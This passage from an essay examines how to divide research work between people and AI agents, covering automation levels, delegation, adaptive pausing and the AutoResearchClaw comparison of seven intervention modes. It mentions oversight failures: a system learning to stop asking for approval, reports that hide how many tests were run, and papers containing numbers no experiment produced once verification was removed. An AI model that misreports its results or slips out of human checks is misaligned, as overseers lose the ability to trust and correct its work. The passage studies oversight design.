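If the agent's ranking is no better than chance, the first probability is 8/40, or 20%, and even a researcher with perfect judgment can't pick the best hypothesis more often than that. If the ranking puts the best hypothesis on the list 60% of the time, a researcher who recognizes it half the time will pick it in 30% of projects. Perfect judgment would raise this only to 60%, because the best hypothesis is missing from the list in the other 40% of projects.

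In all these cases the agent narrows the options and the researcher chooses, so the decision is at level 3. That level includes both shortlists that give the researcher a 20% chance of success and shortlists that give a 60% chance.

The two problems combine if the agent builds the shortlist from trial results. Short trials are noisy, so the top eight will include some hypotheses that did well by chance. The researcher may then choose carefully among eight promising results without knowing about the 32 less promising ones. Showing the researcher all 40 results would help with both problems.

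Stages can still be set at separate levels, but each stage has to pass on more than its output. The person who judges the results needs to know how many tests were run, and the person who chooses from a list needs to know what the agent removed from it.

### The case against levels

Some engineers think levels have problems beyond missing information. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a Defense Science Board task force advising the US Department of Defense, reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" for unmanned vehicles and concluded that they were counterproductive because they focused attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator. They also implied that a vehicle could stay at one level for a whole mission. In practice, a mission involves many functions, often at the same time, and the division of work between person and computer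 can differ for each function and change from moment to moment.

This is a strong objection to giving a whole system one number, but a weaker one to giving it a profile, because the task force didn't oppose dividing the work. Under its own framework, designers should explicitly allocate functions between people and computers, and the allocation can vary with the phase of the mission and with who is deciding, from a vehicle's pilot to the mission commander. A profile that changed during a project would fit that advice fairly well.

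In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) argue that automating a subtask creates new dependencies between the people and machines involved, so designers have to understand the job as a whole. They reject the assumption behind dividing work in this way, which is that a machine can take over part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. They call this belief the substitution myth.

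Suppose a laboratory gives an agent the experiments that a research assistant used to run. This changes the design and analysis stages as well as execution, even though their levels stay the same. The assistant also mentioned odd results over lunch, asked what vague instructions meant and remembered which data files were unreliable. The researcher now has to get this information from logs, write more exact instructions and set spending limits.

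Automation may not save the expected amount of work either. Bradshaw and colleagues cite the "law of stretched systems", by which people use any improvement to do more or work faster. In an example from the Defense Science Board, the armed forces expected to run 20 continuous drone patrols, but demand grew to 85, and it wasn't uncommon for 170 people to support a single patrol. A laboratory that saves 20 hours on execution could similarly start two more projects and have less time to review each one.

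A level also leaves out coordination, meaning how people and machines keep each other informed and adjust to each other's work. For example, two agents that restart crashed runs and then report it are both at level 7. One might report only "run 112 restarted", while the other adds that the restart used a different random seed and that the comparison with run 113 will be 40 minutes late. The second agent is much easier to work with.

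Jamieson and Skraaning, whose simulator studies with nuclear operators cast doubt on predictions based on levels, also argue that the concept leads designers to ask too few questions. While planning highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic agents or one that represents them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the machines. They found no useful guidance in research on levels. A laboratory with several agents and two supervisors must answer the same questions, including who responds to a request for approval.

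Engineers in other industries have had similar trouble. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling where a software architect asked whether anyone present found levels useful, and nobody said yes. This is one anecdote, but the architect's technical group had been reviewing the idea for five or six meetings.

### Kaber, Wickens and Sheridan

The main defense of levels appeared in a 2018 journal issue built around an article by Kaber. Sheridan, Wickens, and Jamieson and Skraaning all wrote commentaries on that article, so Sheridan and Wickens were responding to Kaber, not to his critics.

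Kaber accepts that the evidence is inconsistent. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he would still keep levels because they are handy and human-factors researchers have nothing better to offer designers yet. He wants more detailed models and is open to including ideas such as teamwork and trust. EE World describes his revision of level 3 for automated cars, which gives people a larger part in navigating, monitoring and intervening than the industry's version does.

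Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts badly isn't useful, especially for designing dangerous systems, and that keeping it because there is no replacement discourages people from looking for one. They also doubt there will ever be enough data to support more detailed models. In 1985, Price observed that methods for dividing work between people and machines needed large amounts of data on human performance, which didn't exist and probably never would, and they think he has been right so far.

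Wickens, who defended the model, is more hopeful that researchers can improve it. Sheridan co-invented the ten levels, but he is surprisingly close to the critics in doubting that dividing work between people and machines can become a science.

The critics have the better case about prediction. No laboratory should assume that moving an agent from level 5 to level 7 will reduce a researcher's awareness by a known amount. But levels are still useful for stating what an agent may do without asking, which doesn't require prediction. Software can enforce such rules, and the laboratory needs them before it leaves an agent alone overnight. The critics' objections show that these rules are only part of a design, but not that every stage must have the same rule.

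### Delegating tasks instead of setting levels

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed a more flexible arrangement in 2007, modelled on how people delegate to each other. A manager can give a trusted colleague a goal and leave the method open, or explain one difficult step in detail. Miller and Parasuraman compared this to a sports team's playbook. A coach can call a whole play by name, or change one player's part, because everyone already knows the play. Their prototype used the idea to plan missions for unmanned aircraft.

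On this view, a level of automation is a pattern of roles and permissions across many tasks. In Feng and colleagues' example of a collaborator, the user delegates in roughly this way, giving the agent the reports to read and summarize but keeping the hypotheses and data analysis for themselves.

Delegation suits stages that depend on each other because one instruction can cover several of them. The researcher could tell the agent to test any number of hypotheses, provided it reports how many it tested and confirms the best one once on fresh data. Setting a separate level for each stage offers no obvious way to include that condition.

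But delegation requires the person and the machine to share a model of how the task breaks down. An aircraft's mission has familiar parts, such as taking off, following a route and landing, while research often creates new tasks, as when a strange result suggests an experiment nobody had planned. The researcher also has to know which details to specify. If it never occurs to them that "you may have a point" could count as agreement, they will unknowingly leave the agent to decide whether it does.

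### Levels that change during the work

A laboratory could also keep the levels but change them during the project. Miller and Parasuraman distinguished adaptable automation, where a person makes the change, from adaptive automation, where the machine does. Bradshaw and colleagues warn that neither is a complete solution, because people and machines share many functions so closely that there is no clear point at which one can hand over to the other.

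*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that already uses adaptive automation. Its agents take a research idea through 23 steps to a finished paper. A feature called SmartPause estimates how uncertain the system is at each step and pauses for the researcher's decision when the uncertainty passes a threshold. The threshold adapts, so the system pauses more often at steps where the researcher often overrules it and goes ahead by itself at steps where the researcher nearly always approves.

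This could save a careful researcher a lot of time. But a tired researcher might approve everything without reading it, which would teach the system to stop asking. The system would then have more freedom at the steps nobody had been checking. A safer version would learn only from approvals that followed an independent check.

Fixed triggers avoid this problem. In the running example, the agent could explore at level 7 until a result passed the 5% threshold, then drop to level 5 and wait. The researcher would see the number of tests so far before deciding whether to approve a confirmation. With 40 false hypotheses, this would interrupt the researcher about twice.

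### High automation with high control

In his 2020 framework, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so more automation doesn't have to mean less human control. A bicycle has little automation and a lot of human control, while an airbag has the reverse because nobody could react in time. A modern digital camera has a lot of both. It sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer frames the picture, decides when to take it and can change the settings.

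A research agent could work much like the camera. It could run all 300 experiments by itself and save every answer, so the researcher could change the scoring rule and see new results within minutes. The agent would do more of the work than an assistant with a spreadsheet, and the researcher would have more power to correct it.

Bradshaw and colleagues also use two dimensions, but theirs are how much a machine can do without help and how much it may do without permission. They warn that a very capable machine with little freedom can be a waste, and give the early Mars rovers as an example. NASA didn't fully trust the rovers to act independently, so a large team of engineers controlled them closely. Shneiderman's camera suggests that permission isn't the only way to keep control, since the photographer doesn't approve each focus adjustment but can look at the picture and take another.

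This works for a camera because the photographer can see at once if the picture is blurred. An experiment with the wrong scoring rule looks fine, so a laboratory may need extra checks to reveal the error. Two dimensions are also no better than one at showing how stages depend on each other. For example, a researcher might have excellent control over the report and still not know that it describes only the test that scored best by chance out of 40.

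### Seven ways of involving a person

If dependence between stages matters, human intervention should help much more at some points in a project than at others. The most direct comparison is in AutoResearchClaw, where Liu and colleagues ran each of seven modes once on each of ten small machine-learning topics. Each run either completed a valid paper or failed. Papers were scored from 1 to 10, and those scoring 5 or more counted as accepted.

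| Mode | Where the person steps in | Valid papers out of 10 | Average score | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Choice of literature, experiment design, final quality check | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Choice of literature, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis of results, draft, final quality check | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
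| CoPilot | All six points in the two rows above, and when the system is uncertain | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | The boundaries between phases (eight steps) | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 steps | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues report acceptance as a percentage, apparently of valid papers only, so CoPilot's published rate is 87.5%. The last column converts the percentages to counts. Across all ten topics, the acceptance rate is 70% for CoPilot, 50% for Step-by-Step and 20% for Full-Auto.

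Liu and colleagues conclude that a person helps more by stepping in at a few important points than at every step. Guidance before the experiments raised the average score by 0.25 points over Full-Auto, and guidance after them raised it by 1.05. If the stages were independent, guidance at both points should have added about 1.3 points, but CoPilot gained 3.24. Early guidance can make an experiment feasible, as when it cut one design from 240 combinations of conditions to 60, but the paper may still overstate the result. Late guidance can correct those claims, though it can't supply missing experimental evidence.

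For example, one topic required the system to compare methods of cross-validation, which estimate how well a model will perform on new data. In Full-Auto mode, all eight methods produced identical results with zero error. An automatic check flagged this, but the run continued. The paper passed a check that every number came from a real measurement, because the zeros were real measurements. In CoPilot mode, the system received guidance to make sure that the methods gave different results, and the paper contained a usable comparison.

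### How far to trust the comparison

Liu and colleagues used scripted interventions instead of human participants, so the results can't show whether a researcher would notice the same problems, get tired by the 20th approval or give bad advice. A script can also include a request for exactly the right check, as it did with cross-validation, while a researcher would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

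The poor result for Step-by-Step is puzzling. Liu and colleagues say that each mode received the same guidance at the steps it covered, and Step-by-Step covers all six of CoPilot's main points. It should therefore have received nearly the same help, plus 17 other interventions that were mostly approvals. Liu and colleagues suggest that approvals at unimportant steps add noise, which is possible, but it isn't obvious why a scripted approval would make a paper two points worse. The number of interventions is also unclear, because the results table lists six for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, while the text lists 19 and 29.

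Chance could explain some of the differences. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues ran Full-Auto three times on each topic and kept the best score, which raised the average from 4.03 to 5.62. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three is about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, so the standard deviation between runs on one topic is roughly 1.9 points. Over eight topics, the average difference between two modes would then have a standard error of about 0.9 points.

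CoPilot beat Full-Auto by 3.21 points on topics that both modes completed, a gap that is hard to attribute to luck. Its 2.16-point lead over Step-by-Step is less certain, especially since CoPilot was the best of seven modes. The other six modes are within 1.2 points of each other, so their order means very little. The extra benefit of combining early and late guidance could also be partly due to chance.

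A more basic problem with the scores is that Liu and colleagues don't say who or what scored the papers in this comparison. In the cross-validation example, the scores came from the system's own quality check, which is one of the points where CoPilot gives guidance. Accepted papers are also evidently not always sound. When Liu and colleagues removed the software that verifies numbers, accepted papers rose from three to five out of ten, but three of the five contained numbers that no experiment had produced.

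A larger test covered 25 topics but only two of the seven modes, and it scored the experiments and their analysis instead of the finished paper. All the systems used the same language model.

| Part of the work | The AI Scientist, second version | AIDE-ML | AutoResearchClaw, Full-Auto | AutoResearchClaw, CoPilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Running the experiments | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
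| Analysis | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Overall score | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Guidance made the most difference in analysis, which counts for half of the overall score, but it added only about 0.05 points overall. Full-Auto's lead over The AI Scientist was more than three times as large, so the design of the system mattered more than the guidance. Two AI graders scored each system separately, and human experts checked a subset. The experiments for all 25 topics could run on one processor core in under ten minutes, so the test doesn't show where a person would be most useful in a months-long project.

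### Where to put the checkpoints

The evidence still gives some support to placing checkpoints both before and after the experiments. Gate-Only, with two checkpoints before the experiments and one after, produced as many accepted papers with three interventions as Step-by-Step did with 23. On these figures, a laboratory with little time for review could drop the other 20 without getting fewer accepted papers.

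The calculations for the running example suggest a third place for the researcher to step in, in the middle, when a result first looks positive. The researcher can still ask how many hypotheses the agent tested and require a confirmation on fresh data. Before the experiments there is no count to check, and by the time the agent has written the report, it may have spent the remaining budget following up a false finding.

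A laboratory could test its own checkpoints by planting faults in practice projects, such as eight methods with identical results or a report that gives only the best of 40 tests. One group of researchers would review every step and the other only three steps, with the same total time for each group. The laboratory would count how many planted faults each group caught and how much sound work each group rejected. This would measure what real people notice, which the scripted comparison could not.
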